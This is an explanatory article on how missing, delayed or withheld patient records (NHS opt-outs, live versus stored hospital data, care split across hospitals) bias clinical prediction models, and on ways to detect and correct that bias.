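About 5.6% of people opt out, close to the real rate in England. The true odds ratio between anxiety and cancer is 1, but the ratio in the remaining records is (0.70 × 0.95) / (0.90 × 0.90) = 0.82, so anxiety appears to protect against cancer. A model trained on those records would estimate a cancer risk of 0.78% for people with anxiety (700 of 89,800) and 0.95% for everyone else, when the true risk for both is 1%. Among the next 100,000 patients with anxiety, it would predict 780 cancers, but 1,000 would occur.

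The odds ratio is unbiased whenever s11 × s00 equals s10 × s01. This holds if everyone opts out at the same rate, or if the rate depends on only one of the two conditions. It also holds if both conditions matter but having one does not change the proportional effect of the other on the staying rate. In the example, anxiety alone cuts the staying rate from 95% to 90%. If it cut the rate among cancer patients in the same proportion, 85% of people with both conditions would stay, and the odds ratio would still be 1. The odds ratio is biased because only 70% of them stay.

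A prediction model needs accurate risk estimates as well as an unbiased odds ratio. If 20% of cancer patients and 5% of everyone else opt out, whether or not they have anxiety, the odds ratio stays at 1. But the measured cancer risk falls from 1% to 0.84%, and the model underestimates everyone's risk. If the opt-out rate depends only on anxiety, and the model uses anxiety as an input, its predictions remain correct. Opt-outs linked to the outcome are therefore the more serious problem for calibration.

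### Why researchers cannot measure the bias

The proportions in the 944,350 remaining records would be the same if everyone opted out at the same rate and people with anxiety really did get this cancer less often, with a true odds ratio of 0.82. To decide between the two explanations, the researchers need the four staying rates, which depend on the diagnoses of the people who left. The missing lactate results posed the same problem, but there researchers could use the rest of the patient's record to help guess the result.

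Researchers can correct for differences in opt-out rates that the NHS publishes. In June 2021, 6.37% of people in their thirties had opted out, so an analyst could count each remaining person of that age as 1.07 people. This restores the right mix of ages, but it corrects the rate of an illness only if, within each age group, the people who opted out are as healthy as those who stayed. In Rubin's terms, the data must be missing at random given age. Tazare and colleagues also obtained separate counts for age, sex and area, so they could not see, for example, how many women in their thirties in Oldham had opted out.

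Surveys cannot reliably supply the missing rates. According to medConfidential, about 20% of people tell pollsters that they have opted out, several times the true figure. In Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker*, women reported fewer opt-outs than men, but official statistics show the reverse. Tazare and colleagues cite survey research in which people with experience of poor mental health were more willing to share their data. People with anxiety may therefore opt out less than others, so the direction of the bias in the anxiety example is uncertain.

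NHS England holds both the register of opt-outs and many of the patients' records, so it could publish how many people with each common diagnosis have opted out without releasing anyone's record. But it would have to analyse the data of people who had refused its use for research and planning, and some of them would object to that too.

### The dispute over harm to research

Tazare and colleagues conclude that a high opt-out rate could produce misleading research and poor policy, and that researchers have no adequate way to correct for it. medConfidential replies that, on the best available evidence, "opt outs have no material effect", and that warnings of damage are always hypothetical. The officials behind England's cancer registry predicted that the national opt-out would ruin their data, but medConfidential says it did not. The group also argues that if leaving people with type 1 opt-outs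 out of the pandemic dataset had harmed research, researchers would have said so loudly.

This is weak evidence against bias, because researchers who cannot see the missing patients would not notice most of the errors. The pandemic dataset also tests only the smaller of the two opt-outs. medConfidential also cites similar opt-out rates in rich and poor areas, but the rates could still differ greatly between people with different diagnoses.

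But medConfidential is right that nobody has shown a real study to be wrong because of opt-outs. The example with an odds ratio of 0.82 also depends on people with both conditions opting out at six times the rate of people with neither. If 95% of people with neither condition stayed in the data, along with 94% of those with only one and 92% of those with both, the observed odds ratio would be 0.99, an error too small to matter in most studies. Before the 2021 rise in opt-outs, CPRD data were broadly representative of the UK population by age, sex, ethnicity and deprivation, according to studies that Tazare and colleagues cite.

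At today's rates, large errors are unlikely for common conditions unless opt-outs are heavily concentrated among certain patients. The risk is higher for rare conditions. In the example, 55,650 people opt out and only 1,000 have both conditions, so most of that group could be missing even though the overall rate is low. The risk is also higher in areas where more people opt out, such as Oldham. The national rate could rise too. According to medConfidential, when pollsters explain the current rules, nearly 50% of people say they would opt out.

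### Foresight and its training data

Foresight is a generative model of patient histories, built by researchers at University College London (UCL) and King's College London. It works like the language model behind a chatbot, with medical events in place of words. Given a patient's diagnoses, procedures, drugs and other coded events in order, it predicts the next event. By generating many possible futures for one patient, the researchers can estimate the chance of an outcome, such as a heart attack within a year.

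NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* describes training data on about 57 million people, with more than 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023. The model is far smaller than current chatbots. It has 243 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the researchers trained it in four days on eight graphics chips, according to *Foresight*, a presentation by one of the developers (Ellershaw, 2025).

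Foresight's GP data came from the pandemic dataset, which excludes people with a type 1 opt-out but includes people with a national one. The launch publicity nevertheless stressed that the data covered everyone, and King's College London's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025) suggested that their "diversity and completeness" could help to reduce health inequalities. In its complaint about the project, *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), medConfidential attributes the inclusion of people with a national opt-out to the pandemic exception. According to DESIblitz, the NHS instead said that the national opt-out does not cover de-identified data.

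The NHS also said that Foresight left out people who had refused to share their GP data. The exclusion may apply only to their GP records because, as ZME Science notes, a type 1 opt-out does not cover hospital, vaccination or registry data. If those data stayed in, up to 2 million people could appear in the training data with hospital stays and vaccinations but no GP visits. A model cannot distinguish them from people who never see a GP and reach hospital only when they are seriously ill. It would learn one average risk for both groups, which could be wrong for each. Patients who opt out now cannot withdraw from the existing model, because the developers cannot remove one person's record after training.

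### The pause and the preprint

NHS England paused Foresight after a complaint about how the researchers had obtained the data, not about opt-outs. On 29 May 2025 a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners asked for a pause. Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) reported that the committee's members had not known that researchers were using GP data collected for COVID-19 research to train an AI model. NHS England replied that a GP advisory group had reviewed the data-sharing agreement, but medConfidential searched the group's minutes and found no mention of the model. The group could have reviewed the agreement without discussing the model, because the agreement covered a much broader programme of research on COVID-19 and heart disease.

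The Information Commissioner, who enforces UK data protection law, also looked into the case. According to medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, the Commissioner found that NHS England was legally responsible for the data and that Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), the institute that arranged access, was not. medConfidential disputes HDR UK's account of its role. The project was still on hold when medConfidential wrote about it in 2026. The team had not applied for approval to restart it, according to medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026).

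The researchers published a preprint in August 2026. In the passage that medConfidential quotes, they report that they had trained several versions of the model, including one on the full dataset. They had also predicted COVID-19 outcomes for test patients and calculated summary measures of accuracy. But they had not asked to take these results out of NHS England's secure computer system before the pause, so the preprint contains no performance figures. Ellershaw's presentation shows that the team planned to check AUROC and calibration, compare results by age, sex and ethnicity, and test the model against a simpler one.

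Even those results would not reveal errors caused by the missing records, as with the redacted US claims. However, the pandemic dataset offers a rare chance to study the national opt-out because it includes the GP records of people who registered one. NHS England could compare a model trained on the full dataset with one trained without those people's records.

### The planned single patient record

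In February 2026 the health secretary issued a direction that allows the pandemic dataset to be used for purposes beyond COVID-19, with type 1 opt-outs still in force, according to medConfidential's *A Warning for Experts by Experience*. The Health Bill would go further and create a single patient record, bringing together the data of everyone in England. The bill had not yet become law on 1 December 2026, when PoliticsHome's *The single patient record must have trust built into it* argued that it should guarantee patients' rights.

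A combined record could close many of the gaps left when a patient's data are spread across several systems. But it could also lead more people to opt out, which would remove all of their data from research datasets. In a May bulletin, medConfidential (2026) warned that ministers might weaken or abolish the opt-outs, though it noted that nothing had changed yet. Without opt-outs, this source of selection bias would disappear, but some patients might tell their doctors less.

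### Models that penalise people for a blank field

Patients can also stay in a dataset and decline to answer one question. A model may then treat the refusal as evidence about them. *I Prefer Not To Say* (Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a health insurer that asks every customer for their age and state of residence and offers an optional fitness app. People who wear fitness trackers tend to exercise more, so customers who decline the app are less fit on average, which is a case of informative missingness. A model trained on these data learns to predict higher costs for them, although they never agreed to reveal anything about their fitness.

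Suppose 100 customers of the same age live in the same state. The 50 who use the app cost the insurer an average of £800 each, and the 50 who do not cost £1,200. An ordinary model predicts £1,200 for someone without the app, 20% more than the £1,000 average for their age and state. In experiments, Leemann and colleagues found that predictions for people who withheld data could be almost 20% worse than their other details justified.

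They propose a rule called Protected User Consent. If a customer withholds the optional value, the model must predict the average for everyone with the same basic details, including those who shared it. If a customer shares the value, the model may use it:

- Value withheld: prediction = E[Y | b]
- Value shared: prediction = E[Y | b, A = 1, z]

Here E is the expected value, Y is the cost, b is the customer's basic details, z is the optional value, and A = 1 means that the customer shared it. To train such a model, Leemann and colleagues in effect add copies of sharers' records to the training data with the optional value blanked out, so that blanks no longer come only from people who refused. They prove that no other model that obeys their restriction is more accurate on average, and that theirs is at least as accurate as the best model without the optional value.

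This rule deliberately miscalibrates the model for people who withhold data. The 50 customers without the app each get a prediction of £1,000, and the sharers still get £800 on average. The predictions total £90,000, but the customers cost £100,000, so the insurer has to find the remaining £10,000 elsewhere.

That rule is easier to defend in insurance than in a hospital. An insurance customer benefits from a prediction that is too low, but a patient may lose care because of one. Suppose people who decline to answer a question about alcohol have a 12% risk of readmission, and the rule assigns them the 10% average for their age. A hospital that offers follow-up calls to patients with a predicted risk above 11% would not call them. If the hospital used the missing answer in its prediction, it would call them, but it would also be making an inference they had tried to prevent.

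## An infection model in Michigan: research data against live data

Redaction and opt-outs keep records from developers permanently, but many other gaps last only hours or days, because a value takes time to get from the bedside to the database that a model uses. The value is there when researchers later study the records, but a model on the ward has to predict without it. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) measured the effect at the University of Michigan's hospital by running an infection model on live data for a year, then running it again on the stored records of the same patients.

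### A year of hidden scores

*Clostridioides difficile* is a bacterium that causes diarrhoea and sometimes death, mostly in patients whose antibiotics have killed competing gut bacteria. Each day the Michigan model estimated every adult inpatient's risk of testing positive later in the same stay. It is a weighted formula whose weights change during a stay. The team trained it on 175,934 stays from 2013 to 2017, of which 1,589 (0.9%) led to an infection.

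The team converted each record into 8,070 yes-or-no inputs. Two thirds of them concerned drugs, for example whether the patient had received a certain antibiotic in the previous 90 days. An input like this is never blank. If a prescription has not reached the model yet, the input is "no", the same as for a patient who never had the drug.

From 10 July 2020 to 30 June 2021, the model calculated scores every day, but clinicians did not see them, so the scores could not change anyone's care. That period included 26,864 stays of at least three days, and 188 of them (0.7%) led to an infection.

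### The warehouse and the live feed

The stored data came from a research data warehouse, a database that the university keeps for large studies. Every night a program copied most of the EHR data from the hospital's live system into a second database. Another program then reshaped the data and loaded them into the warehouse. An entry typically took between one day and one week to reach the warehouse. That is fast enough for research, but the warehouse lacked the current drugs and laboratory results of patients still in hospital.

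For the live run, the team built a second data route. New programs fetched data on drugs, vital signs and ward locations from the EHR with a delay of less than eight hours. A typical nursing shift lasts eight hours, and staff may leave non-urgent entries until the end of it. Laboratory results and admissions arrived through the connections that also supply the warehouse. The live route still relied largely on the warehouse for drugs and diagnoses from earlier stays.

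The delay matters because records carry the time of an event, which can be hours before anyone entered it. Suppose a nurse takes a patient's temperature at 6:00 and enters it at 13:00, with 6:00 as the time of measurement. A model that runs at 8:00 does not have that reading. A week later, the data warehouse lists the temperature at 6:00, so a researcher who reconstructs the 8:00 prediction will include it. The test on stored data then uses information that the live model could not have had.

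Laboratory tests create the same problem. A positive blood culture often comes back more than a day after the nurse drew the blood, as Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, a guide for people who build hospital models. They recommend using the time of the result for a model's inputs, but the time of the blood draw for the outcome, because the result describes the patient's condition when the blood was drawn.

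Some entries also change after they arrive. Doctors cancel drug orders, so a live model may count a drug that the stored record no longer shows. In Michigan, the flag that marks a laboratory result as abnormal could appear up to a day after the result. The laboratory could rename a test when the first result led to further testing. Staff also updated patients' weights and home counties during their stays.

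### Splitting the performance gap

A model that does worse on live data than it did on last year's stored data may have suffered from either of two changes. Patients and medical practice may have changed since, which Ötles and colleagues call temporal shift. Or the live route may deliver different data about the same patients, which they call infrastructure shift. To separate the two, they waited until the warehouse had filled up and then extracted the 2020–21 data a second time, from storage. This gave them three measurements of one unchanged model:

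- A = performance on stored data from 2019–20
- B = performance on stored data from 2020–21
- C = performance on live data from 2020–21

The performance gap is A − C. Subtracting B and adding it back leaves the gap unchanged:

A − C = (A − B) + (B − C)

A − B compares data from two different years that came by the same route, so it measures the effect of time. B − C compares data for the same patients and dates that came by two different routes, so it measures the effect of infrastructure.

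| Data | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| A: stored, 2019–20 | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| B: stored, 2020–21 | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| C: live, 2020–21 | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The AUROC gap of 0.011 is the sum of −0.005 for time and 0.016 for infrastructure. The model ranked patients slightly better a year later, but using live data instead of research data worsened the ranking by more than that gain.

The result is reversed for the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, with an infection counted as 1 and no infection as 0. Lower scores are better. The score worsened by 0.023 because of changes over time and by only 0.003 because of infrastructure. The pandemic is a likely reason for the larger increase, since the hospital opened COVID-19 units and other wards had fewer patients.

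The Brier scores suggest that nobody should have read the model's output as a literal risk, although Ötles and colleagues describe the calibration as fair. A model that gave every patient the true average risk of 0.6% would have had a Brier score of about 0.006 in 2019–20. The actual score of 0.163 means that typical predictions were around 40%, partly because the team used each patient's highest prediction from the whole stay. The rise to 0.186 in 2020–21 therefore mainly shows that predictions were even higher that year. Of the patients above a fixed alert threshold, 3.6% became infected in 2019–20 and 2.6% in 2020–21, the live year.

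The AUROC differences are small, and none is statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the whole gap runs from −0.033 to 0.056, so the data are compatible with a live model that is somewhat better or considerably worse. The uncertainty is large because only 188 patients became infected. Each of them accounts for 1/188, or about 0.005, of the AUROC, so three infected patients dropping from the top of the ranking to the bottom in the live data would be enough to produce the 0.016 difference.

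Ötles and colleagues resampled each dataset independently to calculate the interval, although the two 2020–21 datasets contain the same patients. Resampling both versions of a patient's record together would probably have narrowed the interval for the infrastructure part. The split between infrastructure and change over time depends on using the stored data for comparison across both periods. No live route existed in 2019–20, so if the pandemic disrupted data entry on the wards, the damage counts as infrastructure even though a change over time caused it.

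### Which inputs disagreed

The team compared the live and stored versions of every input for every patient and day. Of the 8,070 inputs, 6,178 (77%) differed at least once. Only 1,612 (20%) differed in more than 1% of cases, and many of the inputs had little weight in the formula. The risk scores calculated from the live and stored data had a correlation of 0.9.

To find out which differences mattered, the researchers replaced one group of live inputs at a time with the stored version and recalculated the AUROC. They did this halfway through the year, when the live AUROC stood at 0.769:

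| Inputs replaced with stored data | AUROC | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs in the previous 90 days | 0.787 | +0.018 |
| Drugs in the current stay | 0.774 | +0.005 |
| Ward locations | 0.772 | +0.003 |
| Laboratory results | 0.768 | −0.001 |
| Past diagnoses | 0.767 | −0.002 |
| Vital signs | 0.766 | −0.003 |

Drug history from before the current stay can still be incomplete when the model runs, even though those events are over. A patient who went home on Monday and returned on Thursday may have had antibiotics whose records had not yet reached the warehouse. The team filled this gap with data from the live tables, which did not match the final record exactly. The model also had to identify which earlier visits were hospital admissions, using codes that staff can change afterwards. Recent antibiotics are a major risk factor for this infection, so an error in this history can move a patient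 far down the ranking.

Laboratory results made almost no difference, which is consistent with both routes using the same laboratory connection. Small negative changes, as seen with vital signs, may well be due to chance.

Ötles and colleagues could repair some of the mismatches. The two routes had translated the same ward locations into different codes, which shared processing code would prevent. They also replaced drug orders with records of the drugs nurses had given. Orders are available earlier, but doctors often cancel or change them. Albu and colleagues warn that if researchers correct errors by hand in the development data, and the live system cannot repeat the corrections, the model learns from clean records and then has to predict from faulty ones.

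### Ten days without scores

The model produced no scores from live data on 10 of the 356 days because a fault in the feed of admissions, discharges and transfers delayed some of the data between mid-December 2020 and February 2021.

The failure had a large effect on a few patients. In 46 stays (0.2%), the highest live score and the highest stored score differed by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The failure affected 41 of these stays, nearly all of them for more than seven days. In those stays, the patient's highest score probably fell on a day when the live model was not running.

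Clinicians were not using the scores, so the fault did no harm. If they had relied on the model, the patients in those 41 stays could have gone over a week without a warning.

### What later studies confirmed

The Michigan hospital later used the model in patient care. *Guiding Clostridioides difficile Infection Prevention Efforts in a Hospital Setting With AI* (Tang, Shepard and colleagues, 2025) compared the year before the rollout with 2023, the first full year after it. The model calculated scores before the morning rounds. For high-risk patients in ten units, the software prompted staff to wash their hands with soap, because alcohol does not kill the bacterium's spores. Pharmacists throughout the hospital used the scores to review patients' drugs.

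Infections hardly changed, going from 5.76 to 5.65 per 10,000 patient-days, and the difference was not statistically significant. Use of the antibiotic piperacillin-tazobactam fell from 59.2 to 49.6 days of treatment per 1,000 patient-days. The study had no control group, so other changes at the hospital may have contributed. Tang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.822 for patients admitted in 2021, higher than the 0.767 of the silent year. But the patients were different, so the increase does not show that the hospital had closed the gap between live and stored data. By 2025 the researchers were handing the project over to the hospital, according to Michigan Medicine's *Clinically deployed AI guidance for preventing C. difficile spread*.

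Evidence from two German hospitals also suggests a small loss of performance in live use. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024), a study led by the software vendor Dedalus, covers models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury. Their average AUROC was 0.948 on stored data and 0.942 in live use. This comparison does not separate the effects of time and infrastructure, and it uses scores at discharge, when most late entries have arrived. Less data is available on a patient's first day. The developers prepared for this by adding incomplete copies of records to the training data, which raised the AUROC one day after admission by around 4%.

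In the German study, as in Michigan, the models' ranking of patients changed less than their calibration. The AUROCs stayed stable from year to year, including during the pandemic. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium but not for kidney injury, and the researchers judged the shifts too small to affect the models' clinical usefulness.

### Outages and late claims

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty software update that crashed computers worldwide. Tully, Rao and colleagues were already scanning hospital networks from outside to detect cyberattacks, so they could measure the effect. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025), they report disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals (34%). Of the 1,098 services that failed, 239 dealt directly with patient care, including some laboratory and imaging systems.

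The scans also tested the interfaces through which outside programs request patient records. These stopped responding at 52 organisations, which run 299 hospitals, for a median of 5.1 hours. According to Albu and colleagues, prediction software generally gets its data through interfaces that follow the same standard, FHIR. A model inside a hospital may use a separate connection that kept working, so the scans cannot show how many models lost their data. The scans would also miss any interface that responded but returned incomplete records.

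On 21 February 2024, criminals encrypted much of the software of Change Healthcare, which passes claims and payments between US hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. The company handles 15 billion transactions a year, and one in three patient records passes through its systems, according to the American Hospital Association's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Underscores Urgent Need*. In a survey by the American Medical Association (2024), some medical practices reported that they still had trouble receiving laboratory results electronically after the company had begun to restore its services.

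The cyberattack also disrupted data for research. IQVIA's *Monitoring the Cyberattack* (2024), a notice from a company that sells health data, reported that feeds of pharmacy claims to data firms had stopped. The company expected inconsistent reporting because pharmacies were switching to backup services, but it thought its direct contracts with pharmacies would limit its own losses.

Nobody appears to have published a count of the records that research databases lost. The best available evidence is a study of Medicare payments described in Becker's Hospital Review's *Change Healthcare cyberattack relief funding lacked consistency*. The study included 476 acute care hospitals that received emergency funding. Their Medicare revenue was far below 2023 levels from mid-February to the end of March, then rose above them in April and May. This suggests that many claims were delayed rather than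 lost.

Stored data rarely shows that a claim arrived late. A researcher who extracts the 2024 claims today will find most of that March's patient stays under the dates they occurred. A model running in March 2024 would have had records of far fewer of them, so a test on the stored data would overstate its performance.

Claims arrive late even without an attack. The Chronic Conditions Warehouse's *Original Medicare Claims and Part D Events Maturity* (2026) tracked claims for care in July 2023. Medicare had received 44% of the inpatient claims by the end of July, 93% by the end of August and 96% by the end of September. If 100 patients had a hospital stay that July, a model that uses recent stays to predict readmission would treat 56 of them on 31 July as not having been in hospital, while a test on the finished data would include all 100 stays. Once a claim has arrived, its main diagnosis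 rarely changes, so nearly all of the error comes from missing claims.

### Counting absent values

Ordinary software monitoring checks whether a system is running, how fast it responds and how often it reports errors. A model that receives only half its inputs can pass all of these checks. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) classifies 53% of the publicly verifiable failures it examined as silent, meaning the system kept answering while its output was wrong. Those cases involve language-model systems in general, so the share in hospitals may differ.

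The simplest way to notice a broken feed is to count the missing values in each field every day. Suppose a hospital has 400 inpatients and creatinine is normally missing for 10% of them, or 40 patients. If missing results are independent between patients, the daily count has a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 6. An alarm set at two standard deviations above normal goes off when more than 52 patients have no creatinine result. Tully and colleagues used a similar rule to detect outages. They compared each hospital's count of responding network addresses with the previous two weeks and flagged differences of at least two standard deviations.

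This rule misses small faults that persist. If the count rises to 48 and stays there, it never reaches 52. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the daily excess:

S today = max(0, S yesterday + count − 40 − 3)

The 3 allows for ordinary variation. With a count of 48, S grows by 5 a day and passes an alarm limit of 30 on the seventh day. A single bad day with 60 missing values adds 17, and S returns to zero within six normal days without an alarm. The two rules therefore work well together. *ClinGuard* (2026), a design for supervising clinical AI, uses a CUSUM to compare live inputs with a baseline from a period of silent running. Its software would automatically give the AI less freedom to act when the inputs drift, but the design has not yet produced results.

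Staff record less at weekends, as Albu and colleagues note, so the baseline for a Saturday should come from other Saturdays. A baseline that always covers the previous two weeks will come to include any fault that lasts longer than that. Chance alone pushes a count more than two standard deviations above normal on about 2% of days, so a hospital that set a separate alarm for each of 8,070 inputs could get more than 150 false alarms a day. Monitoring the fields with the most weight in the model, or whole feeds, is more practical.

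Counts of missing values work only if the software can tell a missing value from a real negative. They would have failed for the Michigan drug inputs, because a missing prescription became a "no". *EHRSummarizer* (2026), a design for software that summarises patient records, addresses the same problem for allergies. If a request for allergy data fails, the program is supposed to report that the data are unavailable, because an empty field would suggest that the patient has no allergies.

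### Comparing live and stored inputs

Some faults put wrong values in fields without leaving any blank. The ward locations in Michigan were mistranslated but not missing, so counting blanks would not have revealed the error. To find such errors, a hospital has to save the data the model receives at each prediction, extract the same data from storage later and compare the two. It needs the saved copy because the EHR overwrites old values. Ötles and colleagues wanted a system that could show what the database had contained at any past moment, but hospital records did not offer this.

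*A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a partial solution, a logging system called MedLog. In Bern, Switzerland, MedLog tracked an intensive care model that predicts circulatory or respiratory failure. The model recalculated its scores every five minutes, and MedLog saved the inputs and outputs each time. It also recorded how old each laboratory value was at each prediction and, later, how much time passed before the next measurement. A hospital could use such a log to check whether false alarms are more common when laboratory values are old.

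Most updates to the Michigan records came within 30 days of discharge, so a comparison with stored data is reliable only after about a month. The comparison can explain a fault, but it comes too late to protect the patients on the ward that day. For them, *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) recommends that developers define a fallback in advance, to take over when data are missing or the system crashes. A hospital could, for example, show yesterday's score with its date, or tell staff that no score is available.

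### Detecting shifts without outcomes

Checking a model's accuracy directly would be the most convincing test, but it is slow when outcomes are rare. The Michigan hospital had about 16 infections a month, too few to reveal a moderate fall in AUROC. Shift detection does not require outcomes because it compares only the inputs, using a statistical test to determine whether recent patients' data differ from the reference data by more than chance would explain.

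In *Diagnosing and remediating harmful data shifts for the responsible deployment*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2023) tested this approach on a model that predicted death in hospital within two weeks, using data from 109,802 stays at seven hospitals in the Toronto area. In a simulation covering March 2019 to August 2020, they compared the inputs in a moving 14-day window with the reference data and retrained the model whenever the test found a shift. This worked better than retraining at fixed intervals or leaving the model unchanged. But a shift in the inputs does not always make predictions worse. The test also found a shift among patients aged 45 to 64, for whom the AUROC did not fall.

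Automatic retraining is risky when a broken feed has caused the inputs to shift. If drug records stop arriving, a model retrained on the incomplete data learns to predict without them. When someone repairs the feed, the inputs shift again, and the new model is wrong for the restored data. Staff need to check the feeds before they retrain. A sudden rise in missing values in one field, on one date and across all wards, points to a software fault, whereas a change in the patients usually affects many fields more gradually.

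## Records split between hospitals and between software systems

A value can also be missing because the software does not search where it is stored. A diagnosis may be recorded at another hospital, or in the model's own database under a name that the software does not search for. In Michigan, researchers could compare two versions of each record because late entries eventually reached the research database. When data stay in another system, a hospital usually has no second version to compare.

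### Care at other hospitals

US patients often see doctors at several unconnected organisations, and each organisation's EHR mainly covers the care that organisation provided. Joshua Lin, Sebastian Schneeweiss and colleagues at Harvard Medical School measured how much care is missing from a single system's records. They linked hospital records to Medicare claims, which list nearly all the care Medicare pays for, wherever the patient received it.

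Lin, Rosenthal and colleagues (2020), in *External Validation of an Algorithm to Identify Patients with High Data-Completeness*, studied 80,588 patients in Massachusetts and 33,207 in North Carolina. On average, the Massachusetts system's records held 27% of a patient's encounters and the North Carolina system's held 26%. The researchers calculated this capture rate separately for clinic visits and hospital stays, then averaged the two:

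capture = ½ × (clinic visits in EHR / clinic visits in claims + hospital stays in EHR / hospital stays in claims)

If the EHR contains two of a patient's ten clinic visits and one of their two hospital stays, the patient's capture rate is (0.2 + 0.5) / 2 = 35%. The formula weights the two types of visit equally, even though clinic visits are more numerous, because hospitals code diagnoses more accurately.

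The team then checked 25 conditions and 15 types of drug. They compared the share of patients with each one according to the EHR alone with the share according to the EHR and claims together. They divided the difference by the standard deviation to get a standardised difference. If the combined data show a condition in 30% of patients and the EHR shows it in 10%, the standardised difference is 0.20 / 0.39 = 0.52. Researchers usually accept values below 0.1.

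*Data leakage due to care provided outside of the study* (Lin, 2022), a talk about this research, reports an average standardised difference of 0.53 among patients with less than 10% of their encounters in the EHR and 0.05 among those with at least 80%. A standardised difference of 0.05 is roughly the difference between 30% and 28%.

Claims are also an imperfect standard. They omit care that patients paid for themselves, and some of these files may lack the addiction claims that CMS withheld.

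### Why a missing diagnosis looks like good health

Hospital records contain codes for the diseases a patient has, but rarely for those they don't have. To create an input for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, a developer therefore checks whether the record contains its code. As with the drug inputs in Michigan, a missing code counts as "no". Kar, Bessette and colleagues (2023) point out in *The impact of electronic health record discontinuity on prediction modeling* that this makes a patient whose only cardiologist works at another hospital appear not to have the disease.

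Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 patients have atrial fibrillation and the hospital's records show it for 500 of them. Of the 9,500 patients with a "no", 1,500 have the disease, or 16%. That is close to the 20% rate among all patients, so a "no" says little about whether a patient has it. If the records showed 1,800 of the cases, only 200 of the 8,200 patients with a "no" would have the disease, or 2.4%. In general, if a share p of patients have a disease, the EHR shows a share s of those cases, and nobody has the code by mistake, then:

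P(disease | no code) = p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

As with the redacted claims, there is no blank for imputation to fill. An analyst could treat every "no" as a possible gap, but would then need to estimate s, which usually requires outside records.

### Predictions with and without outside records

Lin's talk shows how much outside records can improve a prediction. The researchers used a comorbidity score, which adds up points for a patient's illnesses, to predict death within a year. They calculated it first from the EHR alone and then from the EHR and claims together. The table gives the AUROCs for four groups of patients, divided by how complete a separate model expected their records to be:

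| Expected completeness of the EHR | EHR only | EHR and claims |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 0.562 | 0.806 |
| Second quarter | 0.678 | 0.824 |
| Third quarter | 0.769 | 0.848 |
| Highest quarter | 0.838 | 0.866 |

The patients in each row are the same, so the difference comes from the records. For the lowest quarter, the score based on the EHR alone was little better than guessing, but the same score worked well once the claims supplied the missing diagnoses.

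These gaps could also affect treatment. Doctors use the CHA2DS2-VASc score to decide which patients with atrial fibrillation need a blood thinner. When the researchers calculated the score from the Massachusetts system's EHR alone, they put 55% of patients with less complete records in the wrong risk category, compared with 16% of those with more complete records.

Kar and colleagues studied models that learn from incomplete records. They trained models on 180,950 older patients with heart disease or related conditions in one Massachusetts hospital network and tested them on 103,061 patients in another. In each network, they separated the 20% of patients with the most complete records, as estimated by Lin's method, from the rest.

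In the group with less complete records, a model that predicted heart attacks and strokes within a year had an AUROC of 0.750 when the researchers counted only events in the hospital's own records. When they added events from claims, the AUROC fell to 0.659, so the test on the hospital's own data had overstated the model's performance. In the group with the most complete records, the AUROC fell less, from 0.835 to 0.802.

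A likely reason is that the model partly learned to identify who uses the hospital. Regular patients have more diagnoses in its records, and the hospital is more likely to treat and record any heart attack they have. Patients who go elsewhere have few diagnoses or heart attacks on file. The model predicts a low risk for them, and a test on the hospital's own records counts many of those predictions as correct.

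The effect on calibration would be larger. Among the test patients with less complete records, 7.5% had a heart attack or stroke recorded in the EHR, while 26.8% had one recorded in either the EHR or the claims. A model calibrated to the EHR would therefore predict a heart attack or stroke in 75 of every 1,000 such patients, rather than 268. Missing deaths were much less of a problem because the EHR included about 80% of deaths even in this group, and adding the claims hardly changed the AUROC for death.

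The comparison between the two groups is less conclusive because the patients may also differ in other ways. For example, outcomes may be easier to predict for people who get all their care in one place, which could partly explain the better results for patients with complete records. The fall from 0.750 to 0.659 is not affected by such differences because it involves one model and one group of patients.

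Patients can supply some of the missing information. *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance* (2024) reports that a model for type 2 diabetes worked less well for people who had delayed care or struggled to afford it. Adding self-reported conditions significantly improved its predictions for this group. Patients may also know of illnesses that linking hospitals would not reveal, because no connected hospital has them on file.

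### How to identify patients with nearly complete records

Researchers often cannot link an EHR to claims because of privacy concerns or data agreements that forbid it. Lin and colleagues therefore built a model that estimates how much of a patient's care an EHR captures, using the EHR alone. The model uses signs of routine care, such as check-ups, vaccinations and repeated visits to the same doctor, since a patient who gets these at one organisation probably gets most other care there too.

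Merola, Schneeweiss and colleagues, in *Advancing an Algorithm for the Identification of Patients with High Data-Continuity*, updated the model with data on 264,099 Medicare patients. It starts at 0.01 and adds or subtracts an amount for each item in the year's record. A white woman aged 70 might have the following:

- at least two visits to the same provider: 0.03
- a general medical examination: 0.10
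- a BMI measurement: 0.26
- at least one diagnosis: 0.01
- three or four office visits: 0.13
- five to nine different drugs: 0.22
- a flu or pneumonia vaccination: 0.07

Her estimated capture is 83%. If her record contained only an emergency visit (−0.02), one diagnosis and one drug (0.06), the estimate would be 6%.

In a second hospital network, the model had an AUROC of 0.93 for identifying patients with a capture rate of at least 60%. In the first year of data, the average standardised difference for the 20% of patients with the highest estimates was about a quarter of that for everyone else. Researchers can therefore get more accurate data by studying only these patients, but the results may not apply to others. Lin and colleagues found similar patterns of illness in patients with high and low capture, which eases this concern for older people on Medicare.

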